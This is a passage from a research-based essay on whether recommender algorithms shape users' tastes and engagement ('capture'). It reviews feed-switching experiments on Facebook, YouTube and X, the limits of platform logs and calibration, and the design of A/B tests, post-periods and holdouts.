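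People given the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But the researchers surveyed them between two weeks and three months after the start and found no significant change in affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

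Two related experiments also had no detectable effect on political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes one that substantially reduced how much people saw from friends, pages and groups on their own political side. They also saw less uncivil content and less from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. The other experiment removed reshared posts. Andrew Guess discussed all three experiments in an interview for the Niskanen Center, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

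These results are good evidence against large effects on attitudes within three months. They are less informative about capture, because Facebook optimises what people click, watch and come back for, not how they feel about political parties. The chronological feed did change that behaviour, but the fall in time spent could mean only that a ranked feed matches people with posts better. To find out whether the ranked feed had also changed people's habits, researchers would have to give both groups the same feed afterwards and see whether they still behaved differently.

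### Twenty-three minutes of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface so they could control the recommendations, and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In three of the experiments, people watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, half the participants saw three recommendations from the same political side and one from the other, and the other half saw two from each side.

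The recommendations affected what people watched. Among conservatives, the one-sided version lowered the share of liberal videos they chose by 12 percentage points, about as much as it would have if they had chosen at random. Among liberals, it raised the share by 6 points. In one experiment, it also led moderates who had started with a liberal video to watch for 7.3 minutes longer, a large increase given that the average session was 23 minutes.

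Attitudes changed very little. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the same experiment, where conservatives who saw one-sided recommendations moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The fourth experiment assigned people a fixed sequence of videos, either equally extreme throughout or increasingly extreme, and also found little evidence that recommendations radicalise viewers.

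Twenty-three minutes is long for a persuasion experiment. Liu and colleagues reviewed comparable studies from the previous decade and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. But 23 minutes is only about a fifth of the time a typical user of the Chinese short-video app spends there each day. Liu and colleagues say their design cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of susceptible people. In an earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), they also acknowledged practical limits on how small an effect an academic experiment can detect.

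### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments took the algorithm away from people who already had it. If it had already changed them in a lasting way, removing it for a few months might show no effect. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off, without X's cooperation. In summer 2023 they paid active US users of X to stay on either the chronological feed or the algorithmic one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed before the study.

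| | Chronological users given the algorithm | Algorithm users given the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 standard deviations | −0.06, not significant |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | no significant change | no significant change |

The 0.12 shift is modest. On one of the underlying questions, 25.2% of people who had switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who had not. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

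Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and far fewer posts from news organisations. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. People who left the algorithmic feed did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed, so they kept seeing posts from accounts the algorithm may have led them to.

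For capture, the change in whom people followed matters more than the change in their opinions. Platforms naturally treat a follow as evidence of what someone wants because it is a deliberate choice, and here the algorithm had influenced that choice. It had also altered the chronological feed, which researchers often use as a neutral baseline. Among a smaller group who shared their feeds, people who had been switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not. The sample was small, and the true difference could be much smaller or larger, but the result suggests that an unranked feed can still carry the effects of an earlier ranked one.

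People had chosen their original feed, so the comparison between switching on and switching off is not itself randomised. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the data to allow for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may also react to it differently in ways the survey did not measure.

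Other experiments suggest that attitudes respond more readily to some changes to the feed than to others. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds, which changed how they felt about the other party. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that Twitter users felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts chosen by the engagement algorithm than after reading chronological ones. Participants answered questions about each post immediately, so the study does not show that the feeling lasted.

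### From weeks to years

How far a null result over several weeks extends to years depends on how quickly a feed's influence fades. Suppose the feed shifts a user's taste by the same small amount each week, and half of the accumulated shift wears off each week. The shift then reaches 99% of its eventual size within seven weeks. If a study finds no shift by then, the largest shift that its result leaves possible is almost the same for ten years as for seven weeks.

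If only 1% of the shift wears off each week, it reaches just 7% of its eventual size in seven weeks. A seven-week study that ruled out any effect larger than 0.1 standard deviations would still allow an eventual shift of nearly 1.5, which is very large. Switching the feed off has the same weakness, because 93% of the old shift would remain after seven weeks and researchers could easily conclude that there had never been one. Both kinds of short experiment are therefore worst at detecting the slow, lasting changes that matter most for shaping.

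On X, the effect appeared within weeks but did not go away within weeks, which doesn't fit this simple picture. Users can follow an account with one tap, and its posts keep coming until they unfollow it. Effects that work through follows, subscriptions and saved items may therefore appear quickly and fade slowly. Ramón Salaverría, a journalism professor quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), notes that a seven-week study cannot establish what years of exposure do.

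Sometimes short experiments do predict long-run behaviour, and a few weeks were enough to predict how Facebook users respond to the number of ads. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change the ads that 1,810 Facebook users saw. Hiding 82% of the ads for six weeks increased people's time on the site by only 6%, and the effect was still small after 19 weeks. The implied sensitivity to ads was also close to the result of a separate nine-year experiment on Facebook.

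A second part of the experiment replaced users' personalised ads with ads meant for someone else. In the long run, these users spent 13% less time on the site and viewed 13% less content. Facebook also began to supply them with slightly less targeted ads, probably because it had learned from their reactions to the wrong ads. This result concerns ads rather than posts, but it is a rare case in which outsiders altered what a platform showed and saw its later choices change in response.

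All these experiments also leave most of the platform as it was. If one person's feed changes, their friends and the accounts they follow still post for an audience with the usual algorithm. If that algorithm has changed what everyone posts, as the earlier examples from YouTube and US politics suggest can happen, the change affects both groups, so comparing them would not reveal it.

### Users who train the feed

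People's reactions can also depend on a recommender because they know it tracks their behaviour. Someone may skip a song they enjoy to avoid being recommended too many like it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with 750 people and a music player they had built. After a warm-up session, participants read one of three descriptions of how the player learned their tastes. The researchers controlled the songs, so the descriptions could not affect what people heard during the experiment.

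People who read that the player mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who read that it mainly used listening time. The researchers also told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure, which suggests they were trying to influence the recommendations rather than simply following the description.

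In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked to avoid seeing too much of it, and others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. People may do this less often in ordinary use than in a laboratory experiment with explicit instructions, but the experiment shows that their beliefs about an algorithm can change their behaviour even when the content stays the same.

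The formula for matching and shaping assumed that the engagement from a given user and item does not depend on the recommender. That assumption fails when users act strategically. If a company announces that likes now count for more, it will collect more likes, even if its users enjoy the same songs as before. Data collected under the old algorithm will then be a poor guide to how people behave under the new one. The dependence isn't necessarily harmful, since someone who presses "like" to improve their feed gives the platform useful information about what they want. But the company may mistake a change in how people use likes for a change in their tastes.

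### The case for demand

Some researchers argue that people's own preferences determine what they consume much more than algorithms do. On this view, a recommender mainly helps people find what they already want, and critics wrongly blame it for creating those tastes.

A good deal of evidence suggests that users' own preferences account for much of what they do. Most clicks on Amazon's recommendations would have happened anyway, and Netflix would keep most of its engagement with random recommendations. In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?*, a co-author of the Netflix study says that the recommender mostly helps titles of middling popularity, while hits such as *Stranger Things* need little promotion. We would expect this if the system were matching people with programmes that suit them. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a Facebook study in which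 people's own choices did more than the ranking to limit how much opposing political news they saw.

Research on YouTube also suggests that users' own preferences affect what they watch. Liu and colleagues summarise studies which found that people often reach political videos through links on other websites, and that viewers of radical channels tend to subscribe to them and look for similar material elsewhere. Studies using automated accounts have also found that YouTube soon goes back to recommending moderate videos when a viewer goes back to watching them. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, people chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance would predict, whichever set of recommendations they saw.

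The argument is strongest when these findings are combined with the null results on attitudes. In the Meta and YouTube experiments, researchers made large changes to what people saw, but participants' politics hardly changed. If feeds created political demand, those changes should have shifted participants' politics more.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that recommenders rapidly turn ordinary viewers into extremists. It explains less about where demand comes from in general, because it treats subscriptions, follows and viewing histories as independent of the recommender. On X, the algorithm changed whom people followed within seven weeks. A later study of the same users would probably have counted those follows as the users' own choices, and so as evidence of demand.

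Political attitudes are also unusually hard for a recommender to change. People form their political loyalties over many years, with help from family, friends and the news, and have strong reasons to keep them. A habit of watching short videos at one in the morning has fewer outside supports. In the sleep campaign that Luo and colleagues studied, people used the app more at night for eight weeks after a change to at most one video each. This was a single experiment on one app, but unlike surveys of political attitudes, it measured the behaviour that platforms optimise.

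The evidence for the demand-side view is therefore strongest over periods of weeks and for people who already know what they want, such as Amazon shoppers and committed partisans. It is much weaker for feeds that pick the next item automatically, where people have few other ways to find what they would have liked.

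## Why do a platform's own logs not reveal capture?

Most estimates so far rely on changes unrelated to what users wanted, such as a random assignment or a sudden jump in a product's traffic. A platform's ordinary logs can't reveal capture if a captured platform and an uncaptured one would record the same thing, even though those logs are far larger than any experiment.

### Two worlds with the same logs

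Two hypothetical platforms each have one video and a model that predicts what share of viewers will engage with it. In the fixed world, 10% of viewers engage whatever the model predicts. In the responsive world, the share is 0.02 plus 0.8 times the prediction, as in the earlier example of a loop that settles at 0.10. Once both models predict 0.10, the worlds compare as follows.

| | Fixed world | Responsive world |
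|---|---|---|
| Share of viewers who engage | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average squared error | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Engagement if the model predicted 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.108 |
| Engagement if the model predicted 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Raising the prediction by 0.01 does not change engagement in the fixed world but raises it by 0.008 in the responsive one. However, both models always predict 0.10, so the logs cover only the top two rows, where the worlds are identical. More records would measure the 0.10 more precisely but would not distinguish the two worlds. More videos would not help either. The loop in the responsive world multiplies outside appeal by five, so videos with outside appeal of 1%, 2% and 4% get the same engagement there as videos that engage 5%, 10% and 20% of viewers in the fixed world.

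Both models are also calibrated, so when either predicts that 10% of viewers will engage, 10% do. Stricter calibration tests also fail to reveal capture. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an algorithm can efficiently find predictions that are right on average across many chosen groups of people and prediction levels, however strongly the predictions affect the outcome. Someone looking at the resulting data could easily conclude that the model was just very good at predicting.

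Perdomo's result holds even if outcomes jump as the prediction changes, because the model's forecast can be picked at random from two nearby predictions. In one example, an event's chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A model that randomly forecasts either 50% or very slightly more passes the calibration tests almost perfectly.

Offline replay, which scores a new model against old records, has the same weakness. Suppose a company considers a model that predicts 0.05 for the video. Replay gives it an error of 0.0925 in both worlds, slightly worse than the current model's 0.09. That figure is correct in the fixed world, but in the responsive world, deploying the new model would cut engagement to 0.06, so its error would be only 0.0565.

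Records from before the model settled show more, but not enough to tell the worlds apart. In the responsive world, they would show engagement rising after each higher prediction, and an analyst could calculate the slope of 0.8 from them. But a video that was becoming popular regardless of the predictions could produce the same figures. The analyst needs predictions to change for some reason unrelated to the video's appeal.

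*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023), a paper on prediction models in medicine, shows that if a model is well calibrated on data from both before and after its use, its use has not changed the outcomes it predicts. The responsive world's model would fail this check, because only 2% of viewers engaged when the prediction was zero. A large platform seldom has comparable data, since an earlier recommender influenced its old logs. Its new model could pass by having the same influence as the one it replaced.

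### What recorded predictions can add

Most models are deterministic, so they always make the same prediction from the same information. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that in general no amount of data from such models can separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the information behind it. Similarly, a survey from a single year cannot separate the effects of age and year of birth.

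They also identify three exceptions, all of which require the company to record its predictions as well as the outcomes. The first is randomness in the predictions. The second arises when the model is more complicated than the behaviour it predicts. If people's interest in a video rises in a straight line with the time they have spent on its topic, but the model's predictions follow a curve, then any curve in engagement must come from the predictions. The third is a cut-off, such as a feed with only ten places. The videos ranked tenth and eleventh may have almost equal scores but very different exposure, so comparing many such pairs reveals the effect of being shown.

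The exceptions without randomness depend on assumptions that no one can confirm from the logs. People's real interest may itself follow a curve, and a comparison of videos ranked around tenth may not apply to one ranked first or five-hundredth. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on census data with simulated effects. When none of the exceptions held, adding the old predictions as an input worsened forecasts of what would happen under a new model.

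Their framework also assumes that predictions affect outcomes but not the information the model uses. On a feed, that information includes viewing histories that earlier recommendations helped create. Even a perfect estimate would therefore miss passive capture, and the same is true of the Netflix study's estimate.

### Removing the loop with algebra

A bolder approach tries to work backwards from the data to what people would have done without the recommender. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, attempt this with a single table of ratings that has a row for each user and a column for each item. Their model is:

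O = T + H ⊙ (OS)

O is the observed table. T holds the "true" ratings people would have given without the recommender. S records how similarly people rate each pair of items, so OS is what a common type of recommender would predict from each user's existing ratings. H marks the recommendations that users followed and agreed with, and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry.

Nobody can know H without interviewing the users, so Sinha and colleagues replace it with a single probability, *α* (alpha). They also subtract each user's average rating and put the items on a common scale. Each round of recommendations then builds on the last:

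O = T(I + αTᵀT + α²(TᵀT)² + …)

Here I leaves a table unchanged and TᵀT is the similarity between items in the true ratings. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits a ratings table into patterns, such as a tendency to prefer action films to romances, and gives each a strength. If a pattern has true strength *τ* (tau), the series adds up to an observed strength *σ* (sigma) of *τ*/(1 − *ατ*²). Solving for the true strength gives the paper's formula:

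τ = −1/(2ασ) + √(1/(4α²σ²) + 1/α)

The formula shrinks strong patterns far more than weak ones. With *α* at 1, an observed strength of 10 becomes 0.95, while 0.1 becomes 0.099. This makes sense if the loop works as the model assumes, because a recommender that relies on a strong pattern will prompt more ratings that fit that pattern.

The researchers score a dataset by comparing the observed and reconstructed ratings of each item. Without a recommender, the two should lie along a straight line, and the score is the share of ratings that depart from that line by more than a set amount. Netflix's score of 0.27 means that the method flagged 27% of ratings. It does not measure how much of what people watched was caused by the recommender.

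| Dataset | Score |
|---|---|
| Jester, two collections of joke ratings | 0.05 and 0.04 |
| MusicLab, download counts hidden | 0.11 |
| MusicLab, download counts shown | 0.15 |
| Fine Foods | 0.12 |
| RateBeer | 0.15 |
| Wine Ratings | 0.16 |
| BeerAdvocate | 0.22 |
| Netflix | 0.27 |
| MovieLens, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million ratings | 0.28, 0.30 and 0.38 |

Some of this ordering is encouraging. Jester, which had no recommender, scored lowest, and MusicLab scored higher when people could see how often others had downloaded each song. In simulations with 1,000 users and 100 items, the score also rose with the true strength of the recommender. On Netflix, 31 of 40 television programmes scored higher for their first season than for their second, as one would expect if people rarely need a recommendation to continue a series.

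Other results are harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues were surprised that the three alcohol datasets scored higher than Fine Foods. They suggest that drinkers may share standards, such as a wine's age or a beer's strength. If so, a high score can reflect shared tastes rather than a feedback loop. Netflix scored lower than MovieLens, which they attribute to recommendations that suited people's tastes better, but the score might also be low because people followed the recommendations less often.

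The results also depend on *α*, which the researchers did not estimate. They set it to 1 for all the real data because that separated the observed and reconstructed ratings most clearly. If two patterns have observed strengths of 10 and 0.1, a ratio of 100, the formula gives a true ratio of about 10 when *α* is 1 and about 62 when *α* is 0.01. The choice of *α* therefore largely determines how much of the difference the method attributes to the recommender.

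The method's assumptions are the more serious limit on detecting capture. Sinha and colleagues assume that each user's average rating is roughly the same with and without the recommender, and that each round of feedback adds less than the one before. In their words, the recommender's effects "cannot dominate the world". On a captured platform they do dominate, so the method is least reliable where capture is greatest, and a low score is not evidence against capture. More simply, the two worlds have identical logs, so any formula that uses only the logs must give the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one.

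### Following a shock through the system

Ordinary events can supply some of the variation that a settled loop lacks. A news story or a new trend changes what people watch, the recommender reacts, and its reaction may last longer than the event. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a preprint of *Causal Inference out of Control*, propose using this to measure steerability, which is how far consumption changes when the platform changes its action and everything else stays the same. The published version, *Causal Inference out of Control* (2024), calls the same quantity the performative effect. Both use two equations:

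xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁)

Consumption in week *t* is *x*, and the platform's action, such as how many videos of each kind it recommends, is *u*. The function *f* describes how much consumption carries over from the previous week. The researchers want to know *g*, the effect of the previous week's recommendations on consumption. External shocks to consumption are *ξ*. The platform responds to current consumption through *h* and carries over some of its previous action through *r*.

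Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of each week's viewing of cooking videos carries over to the next week and that each recommendation adds 0.03 hours. The platform makes six recommendations for every hour watched that week, plus half as many as it made the week before. Ana and Ben are new users. In week 1, Ana watches two hours and gets 12 recommendations, while Ben, after a baking final on television, watches six hours and gets 36. In week 2, for unrelated reasons, they each watch four hours. Ana now gets 30 recommendations and Ben gets 42, because each total includes half of that user's week 1 recommendations. On average, people in Ana's position then watch 2.9 hours in week 3, and people in Ben's position watch 3.26. Ana and Ben watched equal amounts in week 2, so the extra 0.36 hours must come from the 12 extra recommendations, at 0.03 hours each.

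The comparison works only if the platform is responsive, meaning that its current action depends on past consumption. If it based its recommendations on the current week alone, Ana and Ben would have received the same number in week 2, and there would have been nothing to compare.

It also needs the week 2 shock. Without that shock, Ana would have watched 1.36 hours that week and Ben 4.08, and both would have received about 10.4 recommendations per hour watched, so viewing and recommendations would rise and fall exactly together. An analyst comparing weeks 2 and 3 could not rule out that 81% of viewing carries over by itself and recommendations have no effect. Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks in two consecutive periods are enough to identify the effect on a responsive platform, and that one is not enough in general.

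The logs can reveal capture if every relationship is linear and the analyst has a longer record. With only the week 1 shock, 68% of viewing carries over to week 2, when people have had six recommendations per hour watched. From week 2 to week 3, when they have had 10.4 per hour, 81% carries over. The 4.4 extra recommendations account for the 13-percentage-point rise, which again comes to 0.03 hours per recommendation. This calculation would give the wrong answer if the effect of recommendations levelled off as their number grew.

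### When outside variation runs short

The general theorem requires shocks that could push consumption to any level. Real events are more limited, and some combinations of viewing and recommendations may never occur. If cooking and gardening videos always rise and fall together, for instance, researchers can't tell from the data which kind of recommendation had the effect. Cheng and colleagues show that several sets of effects then fit the records equally well.

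Small shocks also make estimates less precise. In a simplified linear case, the upper bound on squared error is inversely proportional to the variance of the earlier shock. If that shock is a tenth as large and nothing else changes, the analyst needs about 100 times as many records to get the same bound.

Matching people on longer histories can make the shortage worse. Ben's baking final may have given him an interest that his four hours in week 2 did not fully reflect, in which case he would have watched more in week 3 anyway. Comparing people with the same history over many weeks would reduce this error, but fewer people match over a longer period. In a test on US avocado sales, where price stood in for the platform's action, the researchers had data for every combination of price and past sales pattern when they used one past period. When they used nine, they had no high-price data for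 half of the past sales patterns that occurred.

Cheng and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulated recommender whose users rated a topic one point higher if they had recently seen it. Their method estimated one user's average rating as 4.74 when it used one previous step, close to the true 4.76. Users' ratings depended on three previous steps, but using all three left gaps in the data. When the researchers filled the gaps with the user's average rating, the estimate was too low. An analyst who did this on a real platform could mistake a shortage of data for a lack of influence.

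Unlike Sinha and colleagues' algebra, this approach does not assume that the recommender's influence is small. Shocks can occur on a captured platform, and in the responsive world the loop would magnify them. But the shocks must show up in the logs, which is less certain on a feed that picks each video automatically than on a site where people search. Steerability also includes ordinary matching, so it can show that the signal depends on the platform but not whether anyone's tastes have changed.

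### Warning signs with innocent explanations

People who suspect capture often look for simpler patterns, such as users watching a narrower range of things. A feedback loop can cause this. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* reports simulations in which the variety of what each person consumed fell over time with every recommender and dataset, as long as people accepted recommendations at a constant rate. But people also narrow their choices as they find out what they like. Someone who tries six kinds of exercise video in January and watches only yoga by March may have settled on yoga without the feed's influence. And not all feedback loops narrow individual choice, as the simulated shop of Barlacchi and colleagues showed.

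Rising predictability is just as ambiguous. A platform may predict people better because it has made them easier to predict, or because it has more data and a better model. An analyst can partly separate these explanations by leaving an old model unchanged and testing it on new data. If its accuracy improves, changes to the model can't be the reason. The users may have changed, but unpredictable users may also have left, or a quiet news month may have made everyone's viewing more regular.

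Even when a model has made people more predictable, the change may be good for them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival but benefit more from the treatment. If the hospital previously treated everyone, these patients now lose treatment and die sooner. If it previously treated nobody and the treatment helps the patients it now selects, those patients live longer. In both cases, the model becomes better at distinguishing patients who will live longer from those who will not.

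A change in who uses a platform can make engagement rise while satisfaction in surveys falls, a pattern that looks more worrying because it suggests that people are using the platform more but liking it less. Suppose 1,000 users spend an hour a day on an app and rate it 8 out of 10. A rival closes, and 500 of its users arrive, who spend 90 minutes a day on the app and rate it 6. Average use rises to 70 minutes and the average rating falls to 7.3, though nobody has changed their habits or opinion of the app. Following the same users over time would rule out that explanation, but not a war or an election that made them watch more news and feel worse. Capture can also occur without engagement rising as satisfaction falls, as with the viewer whose feed led them to enjoy chess.

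## Which experiments inside a platform reveal capture?

A company that runs a platform can change the system for some users and leave it alone for others, which an analyst with only the platform's logs cannot do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts estimated that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 such experiments a year. These are randomised A/B tests, which typically last from three days to three months. A company can run thousands of these tests without learning how much of its engagement it produces itself.

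### What an ordinary A/B test cancels out

An ordinary A/B test can't detect passive capture, because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in how the platform has already changed them. Suppose the company with the two-topic feed has shown equal amounts of A and B for so long that half its users are now fans of B. It then tests a feed with 60% B against the present one. Clicks in the test group rise at once from 17.5% of items to 18%, so the company adopts the new feed. In the original audience, only 10% of whom were fans, the same change would have lowered clicks from 15.5% to 14.8%. The earlier feed caused this reversal by creating more fans of B, but it created as many in one group as in the other, so comparing the groups can't reveal its effect.

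The test and control groups also affect each other, because both algorithms usually train on the same pool of data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) gives the example of a video feed that ranks by a weighted sum of two predictions: whether a viewer will finish a video and how long they will stay. If a company tests a version with more weight on staying time, the test group sees more long videos, so the shared training data contains more of them. This changes the predictions, and therefore the recommendations, in both groups.

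An ordinary A/B test of two recommendation algorithms evaluates both on a mixture of the data they produce. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They argue that a test should measure the feedback loop within each algorithm but suppress any loop between the two. An ordinary test does neither properly. In the notation of performative prediction, a company wants to know how each model performs on D(*θ*), the data that model would produce alone.

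In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, Brennan and colleagues found that, in the worst cases, an ordinary test exaggerated how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. The error was often lopsided, because one algorithm tried out new items and the other benefited from what the first one found.

Brennan and colleagues also looked for the bias in a test on a large commercial recommender with millions of users. The platform had randomly assigned whole countries to treatment or control and boosted recently published content in the treated ones. People in control countries also watched more recent content if their country's viewing overlapped heavily with that of treated countries. The likely reason is that treated users had shown which new items were good, and the shared system used that information in control countries too. They acknowledge that this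 is a correlation. Countries with similar tastes might have been moving the same way regardless. But a common trend would probably have appeared in the treated countries as well, where overlap made almost no difference.

### Separating the training data

Brennan and colleagues compare three designs that restrict what the algorithms can learn from each other.

- A data-diverted test trains each algorithm only on records from its own users. Both algorithms then have less to learn from, and the loss may hurt one more than the other, especially if the groups differ in size. A company can even out the sizes by adding a third group, which uses the old algorithm but stays out of the comparison.
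- A cluster-randomised test assigns whole clusters of similar users, such as countries. Each algorithm keeps most of the data relevant to its users. However, real clusters overlap, and a test with a few dozen clusters is much less precise than one with millions of separately assigned people.
- A user-corpus co-diverted test divides the items as well as the users, and each group can see only its own share of the catalogue. This blocks more of the sharing, but with an even split each algorithm has half the records and half the items.

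All three designs reduced the bias in the simulations. At the main setting, co-diversion reduced it most and clustering least, but clustering was the only design that did not add an error in the opposite direction. The best design depended on which algorithms the researchers compared.

Si's alternative, weighted training, keeps a single pool of data. A separate model estimates how likely each kind of record is to come from the treatment group. If the groups are equal in size and 80% of records of some kind come from the treatment group, each such record gets a weight of 1.6 in training the treatment algorithm and 0.4 in training the control algorithm. This wastes no data, but it works only if the estimated probabilities are accurate, and Si tested it only in simulations.

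### When a shared-data test picks the wrong winner

Keeping separate data and models for many simultaneous tests is expensive, so companies often share them anyway. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) study when a test with shared data still identifies the better of two bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. They find that the test identifies the better algorithm when the worse one experiments with its options too much, but selects the worse one when it experiments too little.

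In an invented example, a feed chooses between two videos, one clicked by 20% of viewers and the other by 10%. A greedy algorithm always shows whichever has done better so far. Running alone, it gets stuck on the worse video 30% of the time, so its average click rate is 17%. A cautious algorithm picks at random for a tenth of its recommendations, soon finds the better video, and averages 19.5%. When the two are tested against each other with shared data, the greedy algorithm also learns from the cautious one's random picks and gets the full 20%. It wins the test, but when the company gives it to everyone, the click rate falls to 17%.

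In this way, an A/B test can miss capture caused by missing data. The greedy algorithm would normally get stuck on its early results, but during the test it also learns from data collected by its rival. Li and colleagues suggest checking for this while increasing the new version's share of traffic in stages, as platforms usually do. If overall results get worse as the apparent winner gets more traffic, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm. In the example, the decline would appear only once the cautious algorithm had so few users that finding the better video took a long time.

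### Measuring change after the treatment ends

Separate data show what each algorithm does with the users it has, but not whether it has changed them. While studying search ads, Google developed two experiment designs to detect such changes. People who see many poor ads may become less inclined to click on any, which Google calls ads blindness. Running an A/B test for longer does not isolate this effect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the direct effect of a change, such as having more ads on the page, is usually larger and varies with seasons and other updates, so even small variations in it can obscure the slower change in users.

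Google's first solution is a post-period, in which it gives both groups the same treatment after the A/B test and keeps measuring. The tested change no longer has a direct effect, so any remaining differences must come from what the groups experienced during the test. However, results arrive only after the test treatment has ended, which can take several months.

The other design gives results while the experiment is still running. One group sees the new version, B, throughout. Each day, Google also shows B to a fresh random sample from a large pool of people who nearly always see the old version, A. Both groups see B that day, but only the first is used to it. If the first group clicks on 4.5% of ads and the day's sample clicks on 5%, the gap is the effect of their different past exposure to B. Google identifies people by browser cookies, so it calls this a cookie-cookie-day comparison.

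In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) used this method to follow ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The direction depended on the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked on, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the linked pages were. This pattern makes it less likely that the whole effect comes from which cookies happen to survive for months, since there is no reason to expect cookie survival to follow ad quality.

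A lasting drop in how often people click on ads can reverse a business decision. If showing 20% more ads eventually makes people 20% less likely to click on each one, a short test will record 20% more clicks, but total clicks will fall by 4% in the long run. Google found strong long-term effects on phones and cut the number of search ads there by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business.

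The ad studies show that a platform's outputs can change its users' behaviour and that the company can measure the change. Seeing more poor ads made people engage less, so such changes do not always benefit the platform.

### Two complications on a personalised feed

Post-period comparisons rely on both groups being treated the same. Giving them the same algorithm doesn't ensure this on a personalised feed, because the algorithm also uses data on what each person did during the test. The eight weeks after the sleep campaign were in effect a post-period, and the boosted group still behaved differently. The difference could lie in the people, in what the system had learned about them, or in both.

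Luo and colleagues tried to separate these by splitting the number of videos people watched into the number recommended and the share of those that they watched. Recommendations had shifted most towards categories that tend to appear alongside celebrity content, which suggests that the system had updated its model of users. The share watched rose in almost every category, with no such pattern. Luo and colleagues attribute this rise to the system choosing better videos within each category, but they can't fully rule out that users had simply become keener on the app. Time spent on live streams, which the feed's ranking did not affect, stayed the same, and this is some evidence against that alternative.

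A cleaner test would remove the influence of the system's stored user data as well as the treatment. The company could show both groups an identical sequence of videos, or delete their stored data and treat everyone as a new user. The daily comparison needs the same precaution, because a recommender has more data on how people respond to version B after long exposure than on how newcomers do.

Users who leave during an experiment can also distort its results. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a streaming service that adds an ad between streams, using 14 days of click records from 41,768 users with a known, simulated treatment effect added. The ads raised clicks at first, and their long-run effect on the people who stayed was close to zero. But they also made more people leave, so the total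 future value of the group fell. A company that measured only active users would have approved the change. The remedy is to keep counting everyone originally assigned and to record zero engagement for those who have left.

Simionato and colleagues also make the daily comparison more precise. People join a test on different dates, so each joining date gives a separate estimate of how behaviour changes with exposure. The researchers combined these estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and halved the width of the confidence intervals compared with Google's method.

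### Holdouts that last for years

A holdout is a group of users from whom a company withholds a system, or changes to it, for comparison. Since 2013, Facebook has withheld nearly all ads from 0.5% of its users. The main weakness of such tests on existing users is that the effects of earlier ads have to wear off. Facebook avoids this by assigning people to the holdout at random when they open an account.

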